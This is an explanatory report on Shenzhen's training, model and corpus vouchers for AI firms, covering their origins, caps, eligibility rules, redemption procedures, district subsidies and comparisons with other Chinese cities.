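# Shenzhen's compute, model and corpus vouchers for AI firms

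## How Shenzhen came to subsidise AI through vouchers, 2023 to December 2024

Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province in southern China, is home to Huawei and Tencent. Its government uses three kinds of voucher to pay part of what local organisations spend on artificial intelligence. The training voucher (训力券) covers part of the cost of renting computing power. The model voucher (模型券) lowers the price a firm pays to use an existing AI model, and the corpus voucher (语料券) supports the purchase and sharing of data for training models. The city set yearly ceilings for all three in a two-year policy package in December 2024. Before that, it had tried to relieve a shortage of computing power mainly by building more of it.

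### What a voucher is, and what it buys

A voucher of this kind is a promise to cover part of a bill. The rules for the first round are in 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), a guide from the city's science and technology innovation bureau. A firm that signs a contract to rent computing power for 2 million yuan, for example, sends the signed contract to the bureau. If it passes review, the firm receives an approval document, which serves as the voucher and is worth at most 1 million yuan, or half the contract. The bureau pays only once the provider has delivered the computing power and the firm can show what it did with it.

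The computing goes mostly into training, the long process of adjusting the vast quantity of numbers in an AI model, using large amounts of data, until the model's output is useful. The bureau counts several stages as training: pre-training on bulk data, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which scores for the model's outputs guide further adjustment. Running the model afterwards, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, though a popular service produces millions of answers a day. In a later guide to redeeming the vouchers, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) accepted inference only when it was used to check the interim results of training.

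A corpus is a body of training data, such as text, images, recordings or, for robots, records of movement. By July 2026 the Shenzhen Data Exchange, a data marketplace, had gathered more than 1,500 AI corpora, according to *全链自主创新 全域场景落地 深圳人工智能产业加速融入千行百业* (邹, 2026).

Chinese officials measure computing power in petaflops, shortened to P in their notices. One petaflops is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) required companies joining the list of approved providers that year to offer at least 300P. Comparisons with everyday computers are rough. Shenzhen municipality (深圳市) equates one petaflops with about 2,000 ordinary laptops in the glossary to a computing plan of December 2023, while a Xinhua comparison in Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) works out at 500 personal computers. The city rates AI computing by operations on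 16-bit numbers and supercomputers by slower operations on 64-bit numbers, so a figure for one is a poor guide to the other.

### The plans of 2023 and 2024

On 31 May 2023 Shenzhen issued an AI action plan for 2023 and 2024. According to *人工智能产业布局提速* (杨, 杨 and colleagues, 2023), it included a group of funds worth 100 billion yuan, a first list of uses for AI in running the city, and the ambition to become an "AI pioneer city" (人工智能先锋城市). Computing power was already short. In response, the city planned to coordinate its existing machines through a digital platform and to start a third phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain, an AI supercomputing facility, before the end of the year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech hub Shenzhen pushes action plan to boost city's computing resources*.

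Neither of these accounts mentions vouchers in this plan, although people often trace Shenzhen's vouchers to it. For Shenzhen, 杨 and colleagues list funds and applications. They were paying attention to vouchers, since they report in the same article that Shanghai would use innovation vouchers to help private firms rent computing power and storage.

Shenzhen's computing plan of December 2023 set a target of 25,000P of AI computing by 2025. None of its 20 tasks included a voucher. The city planned to lower firms' computing costs by increasing supply, through the opening of the second phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain.

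Another AI action plan followed on 30 July 2024. In *Shenzhen, China's AI Pioneer*, Luo and Chen (2024) counted 22 measures in six areas, including more work on the third phase of Pengcheng Cloud Brain and a new 4,000P Open AI Computing Center, due to open within the year. Shenzhen Daily's *SZ unveils action plan to boost AI development* (2024) also highlighted the 4,000P centre as a central project. Neither report mentions vouchers.

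In November 2024 the innovation bureau approved 11 computing providers and opened the first round of training vouchers. Its guide cites three documents as the legal basis, and neither AI action plan is among them. The first is an industrial plan from March 2024 that made AI its own industry cluster instead of a branch of software, as Shenzhen Daily reported in *City highlights development of low-altitude economy and AI* (2024). The second is the city's set of "ten plans" for economic development in 2024. The third, and the only one with vouchers in its title, is a set of rules from 2020 for managing science and technology innovation vouchers.

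Innovation vouchers are an older tool of Chinese science policy and were not specific to AI. In the south-western city of Chongqing, 重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技创新券专项实施细则* (2019) defines a voucher as an electronic certificate with a money value. Under these rules, technology firms and start-up teams spend vouchers on services that help them innovate, and the city pays out on them afterwards. Shenzhen already had such a scheme and used it for AI computing.

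The cut-off date for the first round may link it to the July plan. Contracts counted if the parties had signed them on or after 31 July 2024, the day after the plan came out. The bureau gives no reason for the date. It may be a coincidence, or the bureau may have regarded the plan as the political starting point without citing it.

The 2023 plan did not create the vouchers. The working terms for an AI voucher date from November 2024, and their original legal basis dates from 2020. The plan is probably credited with the vouchers because it introduced the "pioneer city" slogan, which the city then used in the title of its December 2024 measures. Those measures soon replaced the 2020 rules as the legal basis. For a second batch of training vouchers in 2025, 深圳市科技创新局 (2025) cited the measures and no longer cited the 2020 rules.

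### The measures of 18 December 2024

Shenzhen's industry and information technology bureau issued the "Several Measures for Building an AI Pioneer City" (深工信规〔2024〕13号) a month after the first round opened. Qin, in *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City's AI Sector*, counted 18 measures, 15 of them with financial support. The vouchers are the largest part. Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases 'vouchers' to support AI research and development* (2024) gives their ceilings. Fu's *500 million yuan training coupons, 100 million yuan model coupons* (2024) adds the terms for buying data.

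| Voucher | Yearly ceiling for the city | Largest share of the bill | Most per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 500 million yuan | 50%, or 60% for start-ups | 10 million yuan |
| Model | 100 million yuan | 30% | 2 million yuan |
| Corpus (purchases) | 50 million yuan | 30% | 2 million yuan |

Firms that open their data to others through the city's public data platform can also receive up to 1 million yuan each from the corpus funding.

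The yearly figures are the most the city was prepared to spend, and actual spending could be lower. They also give an idea of the size of the market it had in mind. If every training voucher covered half a bill, 500 million yuan would support about 1 billion yuan of rented computing a year. If each applicant took the maximum, the training budget would run out after 50 applicants. If the model vouchers covered 30% of each purchase, they would support about 330 million yuan of purchases a year.

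Fu lists other yearly ceilings in the package: 300 million yuan for research, 100 million for putting AI to use in key industries, and 50 million for applications in city government and public services. With the vouchers, the ceilings total 1.1 billion yuan a year, 45% of it for the training voucher. Luo, in *Shenzhen showers AI companies, workers with cash to boost local industry*, called the subsidies small compared with what private American firms invest, but read them as a sign of official commitment.

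The December package also split the training voucher in two. In November a firm could use it either to rent computing or to buy the services of a finished model. From 2025 the training voucher covers only computing, and a model voucher has its own rules. The innovation bureau runs the training voucher. The industry bureau runs the model voucher, which is the first of the ten programmes in its operating rules (深圳市工业和信息化局, 2026). The corpus voucher is not one of the ten, and the rules mention it only where they bar firms from claiming the same expense twice. Neither Fu nor Global Times names an office for it.

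The measures took effect at once and have a term of two years, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024), which puts their end in December 2026. (Luo gave a start date one week later.)

### Cost and scarcity

Chinese AI firms had trouble getting computing power at any price in 2024. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, especially the Nvidia chips that most AI developers relied on. That June, Fortune (2024), citing The Information, reported that the video platform Kuaishou had limited access to a test version of its video generator to avoid running short of capacity. The start-up Moonshot AI was warning its chatbot users about peak hours.

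The Financial Times reported in the same year that at least 17 Chinese city governments had promised computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing 'vouchers' to its underpowered start-ups* quotes the report at length. According to the report, start-ups' immediate problem was that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of their Nvidia chips for themselves and important clients, and that internet companies with cloud businesses had cancelled rental contracts. Shenzhen later set a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) per applicant, some five times the $280,000 at the top of the typical range.

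Charlie Chai, an analyst at the research group 86Research, told the newspaper that vouchers would help with cost but "won't help with the scarcity of the resources". If the number of chips for rent is fixed, a subsidy lets more customers bid for the same machines. Some customers gain access they would not otherwise have had, others lose it, and part of the public money goes to the machines' owners through higher prices. Vouchers increase the supply of computing only if the prospect of paying customers persuades somebody to build more.

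How far the objection still applies depends on how supply has changed. When the December measures came out, Fu reported, the open computing centre had 2,000P in operation, half the July plan's figure for that year. Its operator also ran a scheduling platform, which places customers' work on other owners' machines around the country. The platform could reach more than 9,000P, and the operator planned to reach 40,000P by the end of 2025. In September 2026, 南方都市报's *七地探路，真金白银，广东怎么把"算力"卖全球？* (2026) reported that Hetao, the zone on the Hong Kong border where the centre stands, had more than 4,680P built and more than 42,000P within reach of scheduling. The second figure is less impressive than the first, because scheduling gives a Shenzhen firm access to distant machines, many of which would exist anyway and have other customers.

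The bigger addition is a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Its first phase, of 3,000P, started up in 2025. A second phase of 11,000P, with more than 10,000 chips, followed in March 2026, and in July 邹 described the cluster as fully switched on, at 14,000P. The cluster has about a fifth of the roughly 70,000P that 南方都市报 reports for the whole of Guangdong. None of these reports gives a total for Shenzhen, so they do not show whether the city met its target of 25,000P by 2025.

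Shenzhen has far more computing capacity than when Chai spoke, but most of the new supply comes from Chinese-made chips, while the 2024 shortage was of Nvidia chips. The Hetao centre, which uses what Chinese reports call "international mainstream" chips (presumably Nvidia's or similar), has grown by about 2,700P since December 2024. Chinese-made chips have added 14,000P, but a start-up with software written for Nvidia hardware can't switch to them without extra work.

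Some evidence suggests that the Chinese chips can do the job. In June 2026, 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) reported that a team from Huawei and several Shenzhen institutions had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. The chips did useful work on the model at more than 30% of their theoretical speed. The headline's claim that they trained a trillion-scale model is generous, because post-training refines a model that somebody else has already trained, a much smaller task than training one from scratch. The team used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, a fraction of the number in the new cluster.

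DIGITIMES wrote in April 2026 that the difficulty with the full 10,000 chips is feeding, cooling and connecting them reliably through long training runs. Global Times relayed an average daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand for the first phase. If that rate held for 10,000 chips, about three would fail every day, and any of them could interrupt a run.

Demand has kept up with the new machines. The first phase was fully booked, Digital Today reported, citing the South China Morning Post. MENA Startup Digest's *Shenzhen Launches 10,000-Card Huawei AI Cluster to Challenge Global Compute Limits*, a weaker source, puts combined bookings for the two phases at 92%. Vouchers may have helped to fill the cluster, though neither outlet separates customers who used them from those who paid full price. This record fits Chai's distinction well, since construction eased the scarcity and a firm with a voucher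 in 2026 must still compete for machines that are nearly all taken. Futian, the district that includes Hetao, is aiming for 80,000P in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, according to 财联社's *国资下场，"十五五"剑指80000P，深圳福田算力跑出"加速度"* (2026).

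## What each voucher pays for and who qualifies, November 2024 to 2026

The training voucher has changed more than the other two. In November 2024 Shenzhen's innovation bureau offered modest sums for a fairly wide range of purchases. Since 2025 it has offered each applicant much more, but almost entirely for training, and the smallest customers no longer qualify.

### The first round of training vouchers

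Companies, universities and research institutes could apply for vouchers from 19 November to 9 December 2024. Each applicant had to be a separate legal entity operating in Shenzhen and have a signed contract with a listed provider (入库服务机构), a company that Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) had approved to accept vouchers. The bureau would cover up to 50% of the contract, which could be for renting computing power to train a large AI model or for using a finished model, whether the customer installed it on its own machines, ran it in the cloud or sent it requests through an API.

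Small and medium firms, universities and research institutes could receive up to 3 million yuan a year, and larger firms up to 2 million. A firm less than a year old could have 60% of its contract covered if it spent at least 500,000 yuan a year, but only for its first year in the scheme. Established firms had no minimum spend.

The bureau asked applicants for audited accounts, a tax certificate and consent to an audit of the computing. It rejected any application submitted through an agent and kept that rule in later rounds.

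### Higher caps and a minimum bill from 2025

The first round closed nine days before the city issued its December 2024 measures, so its applicants applied under the lower caps. By the second batch of 2025, open from 10 October to 10 November, the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau was applying the measures' cap of 10 million yuan to each applicant, regardless of size. The basic rate was still 50%, and firms under a year old could still get 60%. But every applicant now had to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year, which in 2024 had been a condition only for the higher rate.

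Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) reported that the city would cover up to 60% of businesses' computing costs, but the 60% rate applies only to the newest firms. The rates and the cap were the same in the first redemption guide of 2026, from 深圳市科技创新局 (2026).

The bureau also changed which costs the compute voucher covers. It added inference, but only for checks on training, so a company with a popular chatbot can't claim for the computing that answers its customers. Support for using finished models moved to the model voucher, which has a lower rate. The new rules therefore favored firms that train models over those that build products on another company's model.

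Unredeemed vouchers from the previous year count towards an applicant's limit for the current year. This probably means that a firm still holding 4 million yuan of them can get only 6 million in new ones. An applicant must also supply the qualifications of its project leader and two main team members, with proof that they work full-time in Shenzhen. A company with an office in the city but its researchers in Beijing would struggle to prove this.

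The earliest valid contract date depends on when the provider joined the list. Under the checklist for the next round, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点* (2026), contracts must be signed by the end of 2026 and no earlier than 9 December 2024 with the first batch of providers, 7 April 2025 with the second and 14 November 2025 with the third. The first round closed on 9 December 2024, so a firm that signed a contract in autumn 2024 but missed the three-week window could not claim for it later.

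### Who can sell the computing

Customers can spend the voucher only with cloud providers on the city's list. To join the list in late 2025, a provider needed a national telecoms licence for data-centre or internet-access services, at least 300P of AI computing to offer, and a platform that logs how much each customer uses. It also had to be a legal entity in Shenzhen or the local branch of a company from elsewhere. 深圳市科技创新局 set no limit on the number of providers, and those it admitted in that batch stay on the list until 31 December 2026.

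Judging by the city's Huawei cluster, 300P takes roughly 300 chips. That is too many for a small server-rental business, but a telecoms operator or a mid-sized cloud company could easily supply them. The bureau requires a provider to have a basis for serving customers in Shenzhen but does not say the machines must be there, which seems to let scheduling platforms qualify.

A listed provider can't hold vouchers itself or be paid for serving a related company. In a 2025 redemption guide, 深圳市科技创新局 ruled out any investment, control, joint founding or ownership ties between provider and customer. Without such a rule, a corporate group could sell computing to its own subsidiary at an inflated price and have the city pay half. But the bureau applies the condition only at redemption and does not list it among the requirements for applicants, so a subsidiary that rents from its parent could win an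 award and then be unable to redeem it.

### Do the chips have to be Chinese?

The bureau's 2024 and 2025 application guides for the city's training voucher set no condition on the make of the chips, and neither do its requirements for providers. The 2026 checklist has seven points, covering such things as the applicant's legal status, the contract and other public funding, and none concerns chips. The bureau could still informally prefer Chinese hardware when money is short, but its published criteria give it no grounds for doing so.

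Longgang district, in the north-east of Shenzhen, encourages firms in the terms of its own compute voucher to use Chinese-made computing and computing from the district itself. Beijing set the same minimum of 300P for providers in its new scheme but encourages them to use Chinese chips and software, as 北京青年报 reported in *北京首次发放"算力创新券"* (2026). Shenzhen's own guides include no such encouragement, which is unlikely to be an oversight given that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, is in the city.

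Shenzhen may have no rule against foreign chips because computing power was in short supply. In December 2024, Yicai Global described the Hetao computing centre, which has "international mainstream" chips, as the core of the city's local computing supply. Banning foreign chips would have stopped voucher holders from using the centre during the shortage.

A firm's training voucher is worth the same whether or not it switches to Chinese hardware, but the city subsidises the switch through a separate programme. Shenzhen's industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局) supports centres that help firms adapt their models and applications to Chinese chips and software. It covers up to 30% of what a firm pays for this work, to a maximum of 1.5 million yuan per firm, and sends the money to the centre. Rented computing could make up only 20% of the eligible costs until May 2026, when the bureau raised the limit to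 50%.

### What an award comes to

The amounts below are the most an applicant could be awarded under each set of rules, assuming the whole bill falls in one year and the applicant holds no unredeemed vouchers.

| Applicant | Yearly computing bill | November 2024 rules | Rules since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 400,000 yuan | 200,000 (50%) | Nothing |
| Small firm | 4 million yuan | 2 million (50%) | 2 million (50%) |
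| Firm under a year old | 4 million yuan | 2.4 million (60%) | 2.4 million (60%) |
| Small firm | 30 million yuan | 3 million (10%) | 10 million (33%) |
| Large firm | 30 million yuan | 2 million (7%) | 10 million (33%) |

The voucher for a bill of 4 million yuan has not changed. In 2024, the voucher stopped growing once a small firm's bill reached 6 million yuan or a large firm's reached 4 million. For established firms, it now grows until the bill reaches 20 million. New firms get extra help, but they reach the cap with a bill of about 16.7 million yuan, and for bills of 20 million or more they receive the same amount as established firms.

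The yearly budget can fund 50 applicants at the full cap, compared with 166 at the old cap for small firms. A firm that just meets the new minimum spends 500,000 yuan and receives 250,000, so one applicant at the cap uses as much of the budget as 40 firms at the minimum.

The design favours companies with large training budgets, though not the very largest. A firm with a bill of 20 million yuan can recover half of it, while one that spends 200 million recovers 5%, which is unlikely to change its plans. In 2024 the bureau gave small firms a higher cap, but it dropped that distinction when it raised the limit. The change is reasonable in that any substantial training run costs millions, and a voucher for 50,000 yuan takes about as much paperwork as one for 5 million. But small companies trying out an idea on a few rented chips now get nothing from the city, and a few hundred thousand yuan might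 matter most to them.

The minimum is poorly suited to the one-person AI companies that the city also wants to attract. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* describes a plan that offers them training vouchers of up to 10 million yuan, but a founder working alone would have to rent half a million yuan of computing a year before receiving any. Under the same plan, districts issue "smart vouchers" to firms in designated start-up communities to offset their early computing, model and data costs. These are probably more useful to a founder without investors.

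### Model vouchers

Under the industry bureau's operating rules, the model voucher covers subscriptions, API fees, model platforms and tools for building agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Shenzhen Daily's description of the voucher as support for "model development" is therefore misleading. The model can run in the cloud, on the buyer's own servers or on a device such as a phone. Only firms doing business in Shenzhen can apply, so universities and research institutes are excluded, though they can get training vouchers.

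The voucher covers up to 30% of a purchase. The Shenzhen Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology normally limits each firm to 1 million yuan a year, which a firm reaches with purchases of about 3.3 million yuan. The absolute maximum, reported by Shenzhen Daily in February 2026, is 2 million yuan, which requires purchases of about 6.7 million. The bureau gives priority to projects with an AI award or accreditation at provincial level or above, but it does not specify what a firm must do to receive more than 1 million.

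The model voucher covers only models that the developer, or a company related to the developer, has registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Registration is the procedure for offering generative AI to the public in China, and a foreign model that has not gone through it does not qualify. In this respect the model voucher is stricter than the training voucher, which firms can spend on foreign chips. The model's seller must be on the industry bureau's own list and have no ownership link to the buyer.

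The industry bureau's revised rules took effect on 1 May 2026. The bureau cut the minimum purchase from 1 million yuan to 500,000 and dropped the expert review of applications, but kept an audit and a site visit at the payout stage. It said it wanted to help smaller firms and make the scheme easier to use. Applications already in progress on 1 May stay under the 2025 rules, including the old minimum. The service must take place between 1 December 2024 and 31 August 2026.

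Firms that buy models still qualify for less than they did in the first round of training vouchers. In November 2024, a firm that bought 4 million yuan of model services could get 2 million. The model voucher covers 30% of the same bill, or 1.2 million, but the normal limit reduces that to 1 million. A firm with a bill of 600,000 yuan could get 300,000 in 2024 and nothing under the 2025 rules. Since May 2026, it can get 180,000.

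### Corpus vouchers

A third office, the city's government services and data bureau, runs the corpus voucher. 深圳市政务服务和数据管理局's *2026年深圳市人工智能语料券专项资金申报指南* (2026) sets out the terms for the round open from 1 September to 10 November 2026. The scheme is only loosely a voucher, because a company applies after it has bought data or opened its own data to others, and submits the invoices or the published dataset. The company has no promise of support when it signs the contract.

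The bureau pays up to 30% of the cost of data purchases, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year. It sets the sum by a score based on the cost, the amount of data and the results the buyer achieved with it. Awards for the project can raise the score, and so can official recognition of the company as an innovative or specialised small firm. A company that spends 5 million yuan on data could therefore receive up to 1.5 million yuan but isn't guaranteed that amount, which makes this subsidy harder to plan around than the training voucher.

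The buyer must be developing or applying large AI models in Shenzhen, and the project cannot be one that the government is funding or buying. The buyer must purchase the data from an unrelated seller through an exchange that the provincial or city government has approved, so data bought directly from a publisher or labelling firm does not qualify. The exchange checks that the sale is lawful and rates the data's quality, and the buyer needs a compliance report from the exchange or a qualified law firm. For the 2026 round, the parties must have signed the contract between 30 September 2025 and 30 September 2026.

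Companies that open data through the city's public platform can receive up to 400,000 yuan, or between 400,000 and 1 million yuan for a much larger collection. A company qualifies for either level by meeting the threshold for just one kind of data.

| Kind of data opened | For up to 400,000 yuan | For 400,000 to 1 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Text for pre-training | 100,000 items | 60 million items |
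| Labelled text | 10,000 items | 600,000 items |
| Instruction sets or images | 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Audio or video | 100 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Structured data | 100,000 records | 10 million records |
| Robotics: combined text, colour-image and depth data | 10,000 items | 50,000 items |
| Robotics: movement and control data | 10,000 items | 50,000 items |
| Robotics: records of human behaviour | 10,000 items | 50,000 items |
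| Robotics: simulated scenes | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Robotics: digital asset models | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The higher level requires 600 times as much pre-training text as the lower one, but only five times as much movement data, probably because movement data costs more to produce. A company can collect text from existing sources, but someone has to operate a robot or wear sensors to record each movement. As a result, Shenzhen's robot makers can reach the larger reward more easily than companies with text to share.

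The data bureau considers the dataset's size, quality, results and update frequency when setting the reward, and asks for evidence of what the dataset cost to build. A company that takes the reward must keep updating the data for at least a year, at the frequency it promised. If it misses an update, or its updates fail the security check twice, the bureau bars it from all later corpus vouchers.

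## What has been paid out, and the end of the two-year term, 2025 to 2026

Press reports on Shenzhen's vouchers tend to quote budgets. The city can set aside 500 million yuan a year for training vouchers, award less than that, and pay out even less once the work is done. The yearly ceilings are public, but neither the bureaus' guides nor the news reports give a total for awards or payments, so most of what can be inferred about the money comes from the payment rules.

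### From voucher to payment

The computing provider, not its customer, claims the money on a training voucher. The guide from Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) for claims made in October and November 2025 requires the provider to finish the contracted work before applying. The provider must have been on the city's list when it did the work. It submits the final invoice, bank records of what the customer paid from its own funds, records of the computing, and evidence of what the training produced. Inference still counts only if it was used to test the results of training.

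The bureau checks the documents, commissions a further check, publishes the proposed payments for comment, and transfers the money after final approval. It allows itself 60 working days, about 12 weeks, not counting special procedures.

The payment is the smallest of three amounts: the value of the voucher, 50% of the final bill (60% for a start-up), and the limit of 10 million yuan per voucher holder. Suppose a firm has a voucher for 2 million yuan on a contract worth 4 million. If it uses less computing than planned and the final bill is 3 million, the city pays 1.5 million. If the bill rises to 5 million, the city pays only the voucher's value of 2 million.

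The bureau describes the money as support for the voucher holder, but it also states that the applicant, which is the provider, receives the funds. Both statements make sense if the customer uses the voucher to cover up to half the bill and pays the rest itself, and the provider collects the voucher's share from the city. The bureau also requires proof of the customer's own payment, which fits this reading.

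A contract can be redeemed only once, so a provider on a year-long contract gets nothing from the city until the year is over. Several shorter contracts would bring the money in sooner, and the bureau lets a customer claim for more than one.

深圳市科技创新局 kept almost the same terms in its guide for March and April 2026 but tightened the ban on related-party deals. The October ban covered only ties that affect fair dealing in the market. The bureau removed that condition in March, so a provider that part-owns its customer can no longer avoid the ban by arguing that it charged a normal price.

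### Who waits for the money

The bureau accepts claims only in set rounds. The October 2025 round was the third of that year and covered work finished by 30 September. The first round of 2026 opened on 13 March. If there was no other round in between, a provider that finished a job on 1 October had to wait more than five months to apply. Counting 60 working days from the closing date of 13 April, it could expect a decision in early July, nine months after finishing the work.

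This arrangement is fairly favourable to a small firm renting computing. On a contract of 4 million yuan, the firm needs only 2 million in cash if the computing company accepts the voucher for the other half. The computing company then waits to be reimbursed. With ten such customers, it would be waiting for 20 million yuan, which a telecoms operator can manage more easily than a small cloud company. A provider short of cash might charge more, or it might ask the start-up to pay the whole bill up front and refund half later, in which case the start-up would wait for the money instead.

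The bureau also does not specify who bears the loss if it rejects a claim or pays less than expected, so that depends on the contract between the two companies. A start-up that has budgeted for half the bill could owe all of it because the provider's records were poor.

Model vouchers put more strain on the buyer's cash flow because the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology pays the buyer only after seeing receipts for the purchase. A firm that buys model services for 1 million yuan must first pay the full amount, and gets back at most 300,000 yuan. The bureau aims to process redemptions every quarter. It allows 90 working days for its review, not including the audit and site visit.

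The wait can be longest for corpus vouchers. A company that signed a data contract in early October 2025 could apply in the round that Shenzhen's data bureau (深圳市政务服务和数据管理局) opened on 1 September 2026. The round closes on 10 November, and the bureau then has 90 working days to decide, not counting audits and site visits, so its decision may not come until late March 2027. By then the company will have waited almost a year and a half to get back up to 30% of its money.

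Paying late protects the city. If a project collapses or a contract turns out to be a sham, the city has no money to recover from a company that may no longer exist. But the model and corpus vouchers do least for firms that can't afford to pay for the purchase upfront. Other cities are trying to make payment easier. Chengdu, for example, is introducing payouts that need no application, according to 证券时报 (Securities Times).

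### How much the city may have paid

The largest figure in circulation, 4.5 billion yuan, is money the city and its districts planned to raise in 2025, not voucher spending. Lin Yi, the head of the city's AI industry office, announced at a press conference on 23 February 2025 that they would raise it during the year through various channels, as 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025) reported. Lin gave the figure after listing training, model and corpus vouchers and subsidies for putting AI to use. Xinhua then reported that the 4.5 billion would cover up to 60% of firms' computing costs, which makes it sound like a budget for training vouchers alone.

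The ceilings rule that out, because the three vouchers together are limited to 650 million yuan a year, about a seventh of 4.5 billion. Even the full December 2024 package totals only 1.1 billion a year at city level. Most of the 4.5 billion would have to come from the districts and other city programmes. Lin was describing a plan for raising it, not money already spent.

A year later, Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) credited the city with three sums in vouchers that exactly match the yearly ceilings from December 2024. Awards are very unlikely to have matched all three ceilings, so Xinhua was almost certainly repeating the budgeted amounts.

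The ceilings add up to 1.3 billion yuan over two years, including 1 billion for training vouchers. This is a rough upper limit on awards under the measures, though the November 2024 round, which preceded them, may add to the total. Payments will be lower than awards unless every contract runs to its full value and every provider claims successfully.

Payments also lag well behind applications. Firms that applied for training vouchers in October and November 2025 could not have redeemed them before the March 2026 round. The money paid in 2025 was therefore for earlier vouchers, some of them awarded in 2024 under much lower caps. The bureau's rule on unredeemed vouchers suggests it expected a backlog. Payments on training vouchers in 2025 were probably well below 500 million yuan, but the rules don't contain enough information for a closer estimate.

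There is even less evidence about the model voucher. The industry bureau loosened the voucher's rules in May 2026 and may have done so because few firms had applied. But it gave no application numbers, and its aim of helping smaller firms is enough to explain the change.

Adding up the two bureaus' public notices and comparing the totals with their final accounts should give better figures. The industry bureau's rules require it to post each recipient's name and proposed sum on its website for five working days, and the innovation bureau also publishes proposed redemptions. Neither Xinhua nor 环球网 names a company that has received a voucher.

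### Extra money from the districts

Several of Shenzhen's districts run their own subsidies alongside the city's. Longgang's AI measures, in force for three years from 10 January 2025, cover up to 30% of a firm's computing bill, to a maximum of 6 million yuan. They also cover 30% of what software firms pay for model services, up to 2 million yuan a year, and 20% of data purchases, up to 1 million. Unlike the city, Longgang also rewards firms for developing models, with up to 500,000 yuan for each one they register with the national internet regulator.

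Futian covers up to 30% of a computing contract, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, and 10% of data purchases, to a maximum of 500,000 yuan. These terms come from a promotional article that 中华网 (China.com) reposted in July 2026, so they are less certain than Longgang's. The article also mentions "six vouchers" in Nanshan district but gives no terms for them. It lists a revised version of Longgang's measures with the same data limits but no mention of computing, so Longgang's 30% computing rate may be out of date.

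In its checklist for 2026, 深圳市科技创新局 limits total public subsidies for the computing in one project to 50% of the contract. If a district pays 30%, the city can pay at most 20%, rather than its full 50%. The table shows the most an established firm could receive in total, assuming the districts set no minimum bill.

| Computing contract | City alone | City and Longgang | City and Futian |
|---|---|---|---|
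| 400,000 yuan | Nothing | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| 10 million yuan | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 20 million yuan | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 30 million yuan | 10 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| 40 million yuan | 10 million | 16 million | 15 million |

For a contract between 500,000 and 20 million yuan, the district's money only changes which budget pays. It helps firms too small for the city's scheme and those with bills above 20 million yuan, where the cap limits what the city pays.

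A new firm could lose money by accepting a district subsidy. The city alone would cover 60% of a 4 million yuan contract, or 2.4 million. But combined subsidies are limited to 50%, with no exception for start-ups, so any district money would reduce the total to 2 million. The bureau may not apply the rule this literally, but a new firm would do well to ask before applying for both.

The limit applies only to computing. For model services, the industry bureau forbids firms from claiming for the same project from several city departments, and it checks with those departments for duplicates. Its rules set no joint limit with the districts, so on paper a software firm in Longgang could perhaps recover 30% of its bill from the city and another 30% from the district, or 60% in total. For corpus vouchers, the data bureau bars companies from claiming for the same purchase from more than one department,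 but does not make clear whether a district office counts.

### December 2026 and after

The December 2024 measures lapse around 18 December 2026, but the vouchers end on different dates. The model voucher covers services up to 31 August 2026, and the corpus voucher covers contracts signed by 30 September. Training vouchers last longest, covering contracts until 31 December, when the approvals of the providers listed in late 2025 also end.

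Payments will continue into 2027. The March 2026 round of redemptions covered computing finished by 12 April, and vouchers for a contract that runs to the end of December can't be redeemed before the new year. They can still be redeemed after the provider list expires, because a provider only has to have been on the list when it did the work. The industry bureau's rules remain in force until 30 June 2027, which leaves ten months to process claims after the last eligible model service. The data bureau will still be reviewing corpus applications when the measures lapse.

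None of the three bureaus mentions a renewal or a draft successor in its 2026 guides or rules. However, the city's plan for one-person AI companies includes training vouchers and runs through 2027. This suggests that the city expects the vouchers to continue, since it could hardly provide them next year without new rules. If there is a gap, firms in Longgang can still use the district's own subsidies, at a lower rate, until January 2028.

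The industry bureau must also commission an outside evaluation of its programmes, including the model voucher, and use the results to set later budgets and adjust the policy. Its rules set no deadline for the evaluation and do not require it to publish the results.

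## How Shanghai, Beijing and other places compare, 2023 to 2026

Shenzhen was late to adopt compute vouchers. Chengdu started its scheme in 2023 and served as the pilot, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. In October 2023, Trivium China's *Recouping with coupons* covered an early move by Beijing's industry bureau, when many promising AI companies found computing power too expensive. A computing centre in Nanjing was giving away trial vouchers for 24 to 96 hours of machine time, its general manager told 现代快报, but these were closer to free samples than to a public subsidy.

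### How the vouchers spread

The central government took up the idea after a meeting in December 2023. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, included vouchers in its guidance for "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to build large computing clusters in the energy-rich west, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*. By the end of April 2024, Beijing, Guizhou province and the cities of Qingyang, Wuhan and Wuxi, among others, had voucher policies, according to 现代快报. That July, Hangzhou raised its yearly voucher total to 250 million yuan, half of Shenzhen's December 2024 ceiling.

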